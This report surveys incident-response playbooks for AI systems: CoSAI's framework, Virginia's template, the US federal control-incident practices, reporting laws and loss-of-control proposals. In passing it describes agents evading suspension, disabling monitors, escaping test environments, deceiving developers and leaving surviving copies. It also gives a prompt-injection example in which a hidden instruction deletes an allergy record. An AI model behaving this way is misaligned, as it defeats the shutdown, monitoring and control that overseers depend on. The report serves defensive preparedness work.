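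Hospitals that adopted the surgical-crisis checklists saw similar benefits from preparation. Gawande and colleagues report that American sites found problems with equipment and procedures while testing the checklists. One site set up a system that could summon the right staff and equipment with a single paging call, which would help in an emergency even if nobody opened the checklist. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* also reports that exercises improved coordination between agencies and people's understanding of their roles.

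This evidence comes mostly from individual cases and participants' reports. None of these studies compared rehearsed teams with unrehearsed ones on how well they improvised. Rehearsal can also teach the wrong habit, as training did for the operators at Three Mile Island. Exercises should therefore include some events in which the usual response fails. A playbook can also let staff skip a step if they say aloud which one and why, so that a colleague can object.

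### Applying the evidence to AI incidents

Responders to an AI incident will be under stress, so they will probably forget steps much as surgical teams do. If someone had read a short list aloud in the health service's first exercise, the wards would probably have received the allergy message. The medical evidence is most relevant to simple steps like this that are known in advance and easy to forget, such as saving the logs or calling the supplier.

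Playbooks for AI incidents may not help as much as surgical checklists did. The checklists contained steps that doctors already had good reason to think would save lives, but there is much less evidence about which steps stop a faulty AI agent. A team could complete every step in its playbook and still not stop the agent.

Medical emergencies also change less than AI incidents do. A severe allergic reaction looks much the same from one year to the next, but a supplier may update its agent every month, so a drill held in spring may reveal little about the version in use by autumn. Bleeding doesn't adapt to a surgeon's checklist, but an attacker who has read the playbook can plan around it. An agent with access to the playbook's folder might be able to do the same, so the service should store the playbook where the agent can't read it.

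Evidence from real outcomes will take a long time to gather. More than 200,000 operations in Ontario were too few to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Organisations will have far fewer AI incidents to compare, and those incidents will differ more from one another. The AI incidents of 2026 can show where particular plans broke down, but not how often playbooks help.

The health service could get better evidence by copying the surgical trial. Eight shifts could each handle two faults on the test copy, one with the playbook and one from memory. The order, and which fault is handled with the playbook, would be chosen at random. If the playbook made no difference, the chance of all eight shifts doing better with it would be about 1 in 256. The study would be small, but it would take only a few weeks and cost little more than the drills the service already holds.

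It would show whether staff carry out more of the steps. To find out whether the steps work, engineers would have to plant different faults in the test agent and record which responses stopped it, including faults the playbook's writers had not thought of.

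## Playbooks for organisations that build or use AI systems

The health service could write a precise playbook because it knew its agent, its supplier and its records. An industry coalition, the state of Virginia and three federal agencies have published guidance for organisations they know much less about. All of this guidance adapts the ordinary routine for cyber incidents, changing the parts that don't fit AI.

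### What changes for responders

Engineers usually investigate a software fault by trying to reproduce it. With a language model, this can fail even when the fault is real, because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose an agent wrongly alters a record once in every 200 runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that 100 replays all look normal is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. An engineer would need about 600 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Investigators may never find out what happened if nobody saved the records of the original event, so the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends keeping the raw outputs, along with the user's prompt, any settings and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives the model).

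According to ExecutiveGov, participants at NIST's workshop in May 2026 pointed out that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control both the technical records and the means of repair. They recommended contract clauses on notification, audits and evidence. MeriTalk reports that they also saw a conflict between saving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. For a hospital, that information could include a patient's diagnosis.

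Responders also have to find everything that an agent can reach. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, recommended four preparations to the workshop. An organisation should catalogue the accounts, keys and permissions that its software uses, trace where its data go, write down how the system fails, and draw one decision tree for containment. The tree should show what responders can isolate without breaking the service, and the consequences of doing nothing. In the health service's first exercise, one key missing from such a catalogue delayed the team by 90 minutes.

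AI systems are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A software vendor can often fix a flaw by correcting the code and sending every customer the same patch, but a model that invents facts has no single faulty line to correct. Its developer can return to an earlier version, change the instructions, filter the outputs or train the model again, though none of these is certain to remove the fault. Returning to an earlier version helps only if an update introduced the fault.

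Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend far more than they need to if they can't see why a system acted as it did or how far the harm has spread. It recommends assessing beforehand how well people can observe and contain the system.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The coalition published its framework on 27 October 2025. It covers language models, systems that look up documents before they answer, and agents, but leaves general incident response to NIST. It adopts the eight playbook types of CACAO, the machine-readable format. The examples in the last column are invented.

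| Type | Purpose | Example at the health service |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stop an expected threat before it occurs | Remove the agent's access to fields it doesn't need |
| Detection | Look for known signs of trouble | Search the log for changes that nobody requested |
| Investigation | Establish the cause and extent | Trace altered records back to patients' messages |
| Mitigation | Limit the harm without fully fixing the problem | Suspend the agent's write access |
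| Remediation | Return systems to normal | Restore the clean backup |
| Notification | Alert people inside and outside | Send the wards the message about allergies |
| Engagement | Deceive an attacker or learn about one | Plant a fictional patient and see who alters the record |
| Attack | Imitate an attacker in a test | Send the test agent hidden instructions |

A CACAO playbook may therefore cover only one part of a response. The health service's playbook combines at least three of these types, so anyone building it from separate files would have to make sure each file led to the next.

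#### Who does what

The framework includes an example of how to divide the work during an incident. The responsible person does the task, and the accountable person has the final say.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate the technical cause | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
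| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Write the report afterwards | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The row on taking the model offline settles a question that teams otherwise argue about during an incident, but the decision could still be slow if the commander must consult a lawyer at three in the morning. That would bring back much of the delay that pre-authorisation removes, so it would be better to consult the lawyer when writing the playbook. The table also has no column for the people who depend on the model, such as the clinics that would have to take bookings by telephone. The coalition offers the table as an example to adapt, and an organisation should probably add that column and a deputy for the commander.

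A second table, on the upkeep of playbooks, makes product managers accountable for a playbook's severity and priority ratings, with the security team doing the work. Product managers know what an outage would cost, but they also have a strong incentive to keep their product online.

The framework also divides duties between providers (including the developers of models and agents) and the organisations that use their systems. Providers are responsible for the model's basic safety and the computers that run it, while users are responsible for prompts, filters in their own applications, and incident detection. A user may therefore be the first to notice an incident but need the provider's records to explain it.

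#### One sample playbook

The framework has six sample playbooks. The one for prompt injection works like this:

1. Software scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's settings for known attack wording.
2. If the software finds none, the playbook ends.
3. If the wording is in a user's message, the team suspends that session and a person reviews the prompts. If it is in a retrieved document, the team applies stricter checks to the document or removes the offending content. If it is in the agent's settings, the team takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
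4. The security team receives an alert with a trace of what happened.
5. The team records the incident in its register, and the playbook ends.

Suppose a patient's message to the booking agent contains a hidden instruction to delete a recorded allergy. The scan finds the instruction, the session stops and a person reads the messages. But the agent may already have deleted the allergy, and the playbook has no step to restore the record, cancel the agent's keys or warn the ward. The scan looks only for known wording, so it would miss a new kind of attack and the response would end at step 2.

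According to the framework, a playbook should include severity criteria, recovery procedures and approved messages, but the sample has none of these. The sample's file also lists its type as "incident-response", which is not one of the eight types, and uses a step type missing from the framework's list of CACAO steps. Software that follows the standard strictly might reject it. The sample is useful mainly as an outline, since the source of an injected instruction changes what responders should do.

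All six sample playbooks concern attacks. The framework's list of incidents also includes a "rogue" agent that takes unexpected actions, though its example, an agent that closes the curtains when someone says thanks, is mild. Organisations will have to write their own playbooks for more serious incidents of this kind.

### Virginia's template

The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) is much less technical. State agencies fill in their own names and links. Whether or not there is an attacker, it applies when a system gives inaccurate results that affect citizens, when its accuracy falls below the agency's threshold, or when an employee types personal information into an unauthorised chatbot.

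| Time limit | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Tells the system's owner, who stops the system if possible when it is causing material harm; saves evidence; sets the severity level |
| 4 hours | Convenes the response team, establishes who is affected and contains the problem |
| 24 to 48 hours | Notifies the affected people and the authorities |
| 5 business days | Completes the investigation and finds the cause |
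| 10 business days | Corrects records, reverses wrong decisions, and retrains or disables the model |
| 20 business days | Reviews the response |

Staff can measure whether they meet these time limits. The template also includes a letter to affected citizens. Some of the limits are optimistic. In-Q-Tel's guidebook warned that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and an agency whose vendor holds the logs may still not have them after five business days.

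The template sets three severity levels, based partly on how many people's information has reached an unauthorised system: 100 or more for level 1, 10 to 99 for level 2 and fewer than 10 for level 3. The levels are harder to apply to inaccurate systems. The template assigns level 2 to a scenario in which fraud-detection software wrongly flags 50 benefit applications, which delays them. But level 1 includes significantly inaccurate automated decisions that affect benefits, and a delay could reasonably count as affecting them. The difference matters because only a level 1 incident requires the owner to call the agency's lawyer, security officer and data governance officer immediately.

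The template also relies on the system's owner, who decides whether to stop the system, grades the incident and is accountable for leading the investigation. That puts one person in charge of judging a failure of their own system, and the template names no deputy. An agency without AI specialists could still start using the template this week, which would be difficult with the coalition's framework.

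### From the AI Action Plan to the key practices

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for making AI incident response part of existing doctrine "for both the public and private sectors", according to Raunak and Cihon's slides for a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. NIST started by using the workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, to ask whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether incidents caused by AI are any different.

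According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both argued in March 2026 filings to NIST that existing definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. They were referring to the definitions in federal law and in SP 800-61, NIST's main incident guide. A definition that depends largely on lawful authority is hard to apply to an agent that alters patient records with the password its owner gave it.

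The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also gave its views on what governments should require. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between the continuous exchange of safety information, formal notices to an authority, and the work of containing an incident. The Forum rightly warned against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. It also warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, though its members have an interest in longer deadlines because they would have to meet them.

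On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary key practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. CISA described the main concern as "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" (SI is the federal term for AI), as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw on SP 800-61 and on NIST's experience testing advanced models.

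#### What counts as a control incident

The practices concern the "SI control incident". By the account in the National Law Review, an event must meet four conditions to count as one:

- One or more AI agents took the action.
- The action was significant.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary instructed the agent to take it.
- It compromised limits that the operator had set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep people in control.

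A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Control incidents can involve harm outside computer security, such as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission.

The third condition excludes actions caused by a prompt injection or by a backdoor someone planted in the model, because the agencies treat these as instructed. Of the health service's four scenarios, this rules out the hidden message and probably the tampering clerk. A faulty update could qualify if the agent made significant changes that nobody had asked for. An agent that evaded a suspension on its own initiative would certainly qualify.

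There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, since cyber guidance already covers attackers, and records that mix the two kinds of incident would make it hard to tell how often agents exceed their limits unprompted. But responders may need days to find the hidden message or conclude that there wasn't one. Some incidents will also have both causes. For example, an attacker might tell an agent to copy one file, and the agent might switch off a monitor to do so without being told to.

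The definition therefore works better for classifying an incident afterwards than for triggering a playbook. People can also easily disagree about what "significant" and "implicitly" mean, especially when a company is deciding whether an embarrassing event was an incident or a near-miss.

#### Readiness

The agencies advise operators to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". An operator should limit each agent to the access it needs, watch it at several levels and keep the monitoring out of its reach.

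The practices also call for severity scores, drills, outside auditors and a way for outsiders to report problems. The reporting channel is easy to overlook, but when an agent gets out of a test environment, someone at another company may notice before the developer does and will need a way to contact them.

Before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts or resumes, the organisation should complete a structured risk assessment, and senior leaders with the power to refuse should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable. One assessment can cover several runs, which saves work, but a model may gain abilities during training that the assessment did not cover. A sensible playbook would list the changes that require a new assessment, such as access to a new tool.

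Operators should test their controls with both people and AI systems. The agencies add that an AI system should play the attacker only where any actions it takes outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

#### Authority to shut down

The practices call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. Monitor problems are a useful trigger because an operator should be ready to stop an agent that nobody can observe, even without evidence of harm.

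Affected runs should shut down automatically, and similar agents should pause. NIST's workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, so even a commander with full authority could act too late. Automation is also easier to justify during training than in a hospital, because few people depend on a test run. Suppose a pause costs a developer £20,000 and would avert 80% of a £5 million harm. By the earlier formula, pausing is worthwhile if the probability of the harm exceeds 0.02/(0.8 × 5), or 0.5%, which is a tenth of the threshold for suspending the booking agent everywhere.

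People still have decisions to make after an automatic shutdown. The playbook should name who may override the shutdown, and that person should not have a deadline that depends on the run. Pausing one run may cause little disruption, but pausing every agent from the same model could halt a company's research, so someone must also have the authority to stop similar agents for longer.

#### Evidence

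After an incident, operators should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), earlier saved versions, the test environment and the logs, as far as the investigation requires. They should also keep records of actions that the controls rejected, because these might show that an agent that broke in once had been trying for a week.

Logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and written reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one under investigation should cross-check them. Otherwise the investigation might rely on a system with the same fault. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that attackers can target AI tools that analyse evidence, so investigators may need to run those tools in isolation.

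The guidance is less consistent about when to save evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Virginia's ODGA puts stopping a harmful system before preserving evidence. The health service lost 12 minutes in its exercise by saving evidence first. A playbook can tell staff to stop the harm first unless doing so would destroy evidence they need, as switching off a computer can.

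Keeping everything can create legal trouble. The National Law Review article, by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, advises companies to reconcile the practices with their retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident. It also notes that the practices don't address legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure. A company might involve lawyers in its investigation partly for that protection, and outsiders might then learn less from the after-action report.

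#### Conditions for restarting

An operator should rebuild from verified copies of the model, the software around it and its settings, and patch or report any weakness the agent exploited. Before the agents resume, someone should check that monitoring, logging, network limits, permissions and the shutdown mechanism work. The organisation should then document the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

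The operator should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. A replay is a good test of whether a monitor recognises those actions, but it doesn't show that the agent will behave differently or that the monitor would recognise another route to the same result. If the agent misbehaves once in 200 runs, the operator would need about 600 new runs without misbehaviour to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

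Incidents during training need extra care, because what happened may affect what the model learns. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions avoiding a monitor, the model might learn to leave the monitor alone. But it might instead learn to avoid the monitor without saying so, and the developer would lose the best warning sign.

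#### Notification

Operators should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders, because the organisation harmed can see what happened on its own systems but usually has no access to the agent's reasoning.

After meeting their legal duties, operators can voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. CISA's 2025 collaboration playbook had already offered companies a voluntary channel for reporting security incidents. The final practice is to share details with the public as early as feasible where appropriate, though a company can decide that this is rarely appropriate.

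Although the practices are voluntary, the National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. A court could then treat a company's failure to follow the practices as evidence that it acted unreasonably.

### Reporting deadlines

Legal duties vary in whom they cover and when the clock starts.

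| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models report safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
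| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers report serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for those models | Companies that signed the code send a first report | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
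| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers report serious incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 for most others | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

The shortest reporting period doesn't always end first, because the periods can start at different times. If a developer learns of a serious breach on 1 March 2027 and takes three days to determine that it meets New York's definition, the European code requires a report by 6 March, New York by 7 March and California by 16 March. A playbook should therefore have the team record when someone first noticed the problem, when the company determined what it was, and whether anyone was in immediate danger.

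SB 53 and the federal practices also define incidents differently. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can also count, even without injury, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's network might meet neither condition but still cause a control incident under the federal practices. Staff who assume that one definition covers both could leave an incident unreported or send the report to the wrong office.

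All these duties fall on developers and providers, who report to authorities. A hospital that uses an AI agent might not be told about an incident, so it still needs the notification clause in its contract.

### The organisations harmed

The main criticism of the key practices is that they help the companies whose agents cause incidents more than the organisations those agents harm. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, makes this case. It reports that between July and October 2026, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents acting without authorisation during training or evaluation. About half of these reached an outside party. None of the organisations harmed was training or evaluating such an agent at the time. The author puts the true number of cases above 80,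 based on his own tally.

The article also notes that the monitoring advice covers the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The organisation that owns the affected system keeps its own logs of those accounts, and the agent can't easily rewrite those logs. Similarly, a developer is supposed to cancel the credentials it controls, which leaves the victim to find and cancel the rest.

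The article proposes ten changes. These include giving every agent its own short-lived credentials, knowing who owns each agent, and checking agents' descriptions of their actions rather than trusting them. The article also recommends that organisations make themselves easy for AI companies to contact and keep logs for longer than the typical 90 days, since some victims in 2026 waited nearly that long or longer for a warning. Mitiga may benefit if companies buy more security, but most of these steps are inexpensive and sensible whether or not the critique of NIST is fair.

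There is also a good case for the document's narrow scope. A company that trains agents can preserve the model's weights, replay a run and pause every similar agent, while a hospital can do none of these. Advice that covered both would have to be much vaguer or much longer. For the victim, the event is an intrusion, as the article itself recognises, and SP 800-61 already covers intrusions. The practices do tell developers to notify those harmed, and they may also apply to organisations that deploy agents.

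That defence is weakest when an organisation can't tell what kind of intruder it has. Changing the passwords may be enough after a human attacker stops, but when an AI company's test agent stops, copies may still be running, and only the company can confirm that none are. A separate page for recipients, listing the questions to ask the developer in the first hour, would solve much of this problem without broadening the rest of the document.

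### Guidance still to come

IR 8621, NIST's November account of the May workshop, gives no deadlines for the planned update of SP 800-61. NIST has not committed to writing the part on misuse and malfunction, which would be more useful to Virginia's agencies and the health service than the part on cybersecurity. NIST also plans to look at guidance on logs and information sharing, and to set up a community where organisations can compare lessons.

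The contents of the update are still undecided. Nelson asked the workshop which real incidents should motivate new guidance, and what to do about cases where only the attacker uses AI. The victim of such an attack might only need to respond faster.

None of this guidance seems to include results from teams that used it under realistic conditions, although the coalition recommends quarterly tabletop exercises and the federal agencies recommend drills. According to a field-wide research agenda from July 2026, validated playbooks for AI incidents were still lacking. NIST's new community may hold its own tabletop exercises, and it could help most by publishing which steps people missed and which steps they completed but that failed to stop the agent.

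## Government and international playbooks for AI emergencies

The playbooks described so far cover systems that an organisation controls or has a contract for. Suppose the health service suspends its booking agent, but the supplier's other agents make payments for banks and schedule ambulance crews, and some copies now run on rented computers abroad. The health service can't give orders to the banks or a foreign cloud company, and the supplier may have stopped responding.

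A government can do four things in an AI emergency that a company can't. It can compel a cloud company to cut off a customer, if the law allows it. It can coordinate sectors, so that hospitals, banks and ambulance crews get the same warning and don't all compete for the same few engineers. It can speak to the whole public at once, for example through an alert to every mobile phone. It can call another state to ask for help, or to explain that what looks like an attack is an accident.

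Each of these is weaker than it sounds. An American president who proclaims a war or the threat of one can close facilities for wire communication under the Communications Act, but a faulty commercial agent is unlikely to count as either, and a court might not count a data centre as such a facility. Governments also know less than the companies do. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, points out that governments can't coordinate a response to a threat they can't see, and that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail.

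### American preparedness since 2024

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil and colleagues asked how well the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They borrowed their approach from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when.

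When Wasil and colleagues wrote, an executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's reporting law and the voluntary federal key practices of October 2026 have partly replaced it, but developers are now legally required to report incidents mainly to a state, and the federal government may learn about them second-hand.

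Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the task force is to examine how organisations report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the reported charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water. The charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

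Because the task force is limited to existing authorities, it can improve coordination without Congress but can't give an official a new power to switch off an AI system. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a durable strategy with congressional authorisation. Its membership is more promising. It includes the vice president, the defence secretary and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, so some of the people who would have to act together in an emergency will already have met. But the task force's role is to write recommendations, not run a response, and public accounts of it don't name anyone who would take charge in an emergency.

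The task force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It first met in mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that the task force adopted its charter and asked the president's science council to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models.

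On 3 December, members met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that came out of the meeting:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls.
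- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board should have met to review compliance with the accord.

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, so they could prevent some emergencies. They don't specify whom a company would call during one, or what the government would then do. The last deadline falls a day before the task force's report is due, too late for the task force to assess in the report whether the controls work.

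### The first day of a loss of control

Several researchers have written more specifically about loss of control. An official consulting their work on the first day of a suspected emergency would want to know whether it involved loss of control, how to respond, and when to stop.

#### Detection and escalation

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment, and finds weaknesses in all three. Detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Once people can download and modify a model, nobody may be monitoring it.

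The gap in escalation would cause officials the most trouble. No clear thresholds existed for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who speak out.

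They consider firewalls and malware detection essential for containment but warn that these may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible measures. This is sound advice for the year before an emergency, but someone would need to turn it into orders before officials could use it during one.

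#### Three degrees of lost control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research found no agreed definition of loss of control that officials could act on. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would include a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, so the health service's agent would qualify as soon as it changed a record nobody had asked it to change. The International AI Safety Report's definition would exclude that case because it requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

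Stix and colleagues therefore propose degrees. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), with economic damage as a rough stand-in for both. Three groups came out of this:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for events of national importance.
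- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: permanent and of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

The scale should help officials avoid treating every misbehaving chatbot as a national emergency. It is harder to use on the first day, when nobody knows how far the harm will spread or how hard it will be to stop. An event that ends as a bounded loss of control may look like a deviation for its first six hours. An official could reasonably grade an incident by the worst outcome the evidence hasn't ruled out, and lower the grade later.

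Much of the document concerns prevention, despite its title. Stix and colleagues think that too little is known about which abilities and tendencies in a model lead to a loss of control, so they concentrate on three things outside the model that people can decide: where it is deployed, its affordances (the tools and connections through which it can affect the world), and its permissions (what it may do with them). In the health service, the deployment is high-stakes because doctors rely on the records, the connection to the records system is an affordance, and the right to edit allergies is a permission that a booking agent never needed. Removing that permission would have prevented much of the trouble in the earlier examples.

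The document lists emergency response plans as one of the measures that would keep a vulnerable society safe. Its emphasis on prevention is defensible, since nobody could respond to human extinction after it happened. But by the definitions used here, the document is closer to a guide for people who approve AI systems than to a playbook for people who respond to emergencies.

#### Circuit-breakers and escalation

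*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers incidents that prevention has failed to stop. It separates cases in which regaining control is impossible, where no response plan can help, from cases in which it is extremely costly. It then divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In an accidental one, no person or system resists, but systems interact faster than people can follow, or society depends on them too much to switch them off.

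The right response depends on whether an emergency is an accident or involves an adversary. Accidents suit circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops prepared in advance and quick to reset. An adversary can adapt to an automatic stop, so Gruetzemacher instead recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each properly authorised. He sorts both kinds of emergency into three classes by severity.

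| Class | If the system resists control | If the cause is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic stops, and points at which a person must approve |
| 1 | Partial or full network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks |
| 2 | Shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power | Shutdowns in several countries at once, separation of infrastructure that crosses borders |

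US stock exchanges use circuit-breakers that stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Everyone can see the index, and restarting the market is easy. Gruetzemacher argues that governments could install similar devices for AI now with little political difficulty. That seems right for Class 0, but there is no index of how badly a country's AI agents are misbehaving, and separating national networks by mistake would do far more harm than a 15-minute halt in share trading.

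Officials may also be unable to tell an adversary from an accident. In the health service's first exercise, the agent looked as if it was resisting the engineers because the key was missing from their list. Players in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises also struggled to identify the cause, in their case of a national emergency. The safest first steps are those that suit both causes, such as isolating the affected systems. Automatic stops are worth having in either case, as long as nobody relies on them to contain a system that adapts.

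Gruetzemacher also separates containing a system from neutralising it. If officials lift a shutdown while copies survive, the emergency can begin again. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, and the searches are independent. With 100 copies, the chance of finding all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A playbook should therefore state what evidence officials need before they restore normal service, and require them to keep monitoring afterwards for any copies they missed.

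The most severe measures could kill people. A 2018 report by an American advisory council, which Matthews cites, warned that a major failure of the power grid could disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and healthcare. Deliberately shutting off the power could do the same. This is why Gruetzemacher strongly emphasizes resilience measures, such as reserves of food and medicine and backup power supplies. Leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown in time if it does less harm.

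The formula for acting under uncertainty, p > A/(eL), shows how much resilience could matter. Suppose cutting a region's power costs £10 billion and would avert half of a £100 billion harm. The cut is worthwhile if the probability of that harm is above 10/(0.5 × 100), or 20%. If reserves and generators reduce the cost to £4 billion, the threshold falls to 8%. The reserves would also be useful in a storm, so a government can justify them without settling how likely a loss of control is. Gruetzemacher's further claim, that resilience would deter an AI system from trying to take control, is much more speculative, because it assumes the system would weigh its chances of success and hold back if they were poor.

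#### What an official could use

| Proposal | Help on the first day | What planners still have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | A division of the work, and a list of who should have prepared what | The threshold for an emergency and the orders that follow |
| Stix and colleagues | A rough scale of severity, and a record of what the system can reach if someone applied the preventive steps | Most of the response |
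| Gruetzemacher | Containment measures in three classes, and a warning against lifting them early | Detection and verification, which he sets aside, and the names and legal powers for each country |

Mengesha and colleagues' list of capabilities would help a government decide what to build, but it too leaves out triggers. An official's first page could combine the proposals in general terms:

1. In the first hour, the duty official confirms the report with the developer and with somebody outside the company, such as a victim, and names one agency to lead.
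2. By the third hour, the lead agency has asked the companies involved to save their records and suspend the affected agents, and has warned the sectors that use them. It issues a legal order to any company that refuses.
3. By the sixth hour, a minister has told the public what to do, and officials have called the countries where copies may be running.
4. At 12 hours, engineers report whether the agents have stopped. If they haven't, the minister considers wider measures whose side effects are already on paper.
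5. At 24 hours, someone who didn't give the orders reviews them and recommends extending, widening or lifting each one.

The hours are invented, and an incident that spreads in minutes would need automatic stops first. But the steps show how much a government has to arrange beforehand. The second step alone requires a list of companies, a contact in each sector and a legal order that a judge would uphold.

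### China's emergency system

China has extended its general emergency system to cover AI. Since the early 2000s, the government has organised its emergency work under the slogan "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" refers to the emergency plans that every level of government must write. The three systems are the organisations in charge, the procedures they use to work together, and the laws that give them their powers.

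*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI fits into China's emergency management system. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security as an area for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines follow the four phases, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

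A fixed structure like this saves time because officials in every province already know the phases and levels. However, Zhang and colleagues observe that current Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang's group is concerned with catastrophes that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, such as an AI system that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction or that evades its creators and copies itself.

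For these, they propose to add frontier safety policies, which leading AI companies elsewhere already use. In such a policy, a company announces in advance how it will test its models for dangerous abilities, what results would cross a threshold, and which safeguards it will then apply. Companies would write the policy in the first phase of the Chinese system and repeat the tests at set intervals in the second. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require both the policies and the tests.

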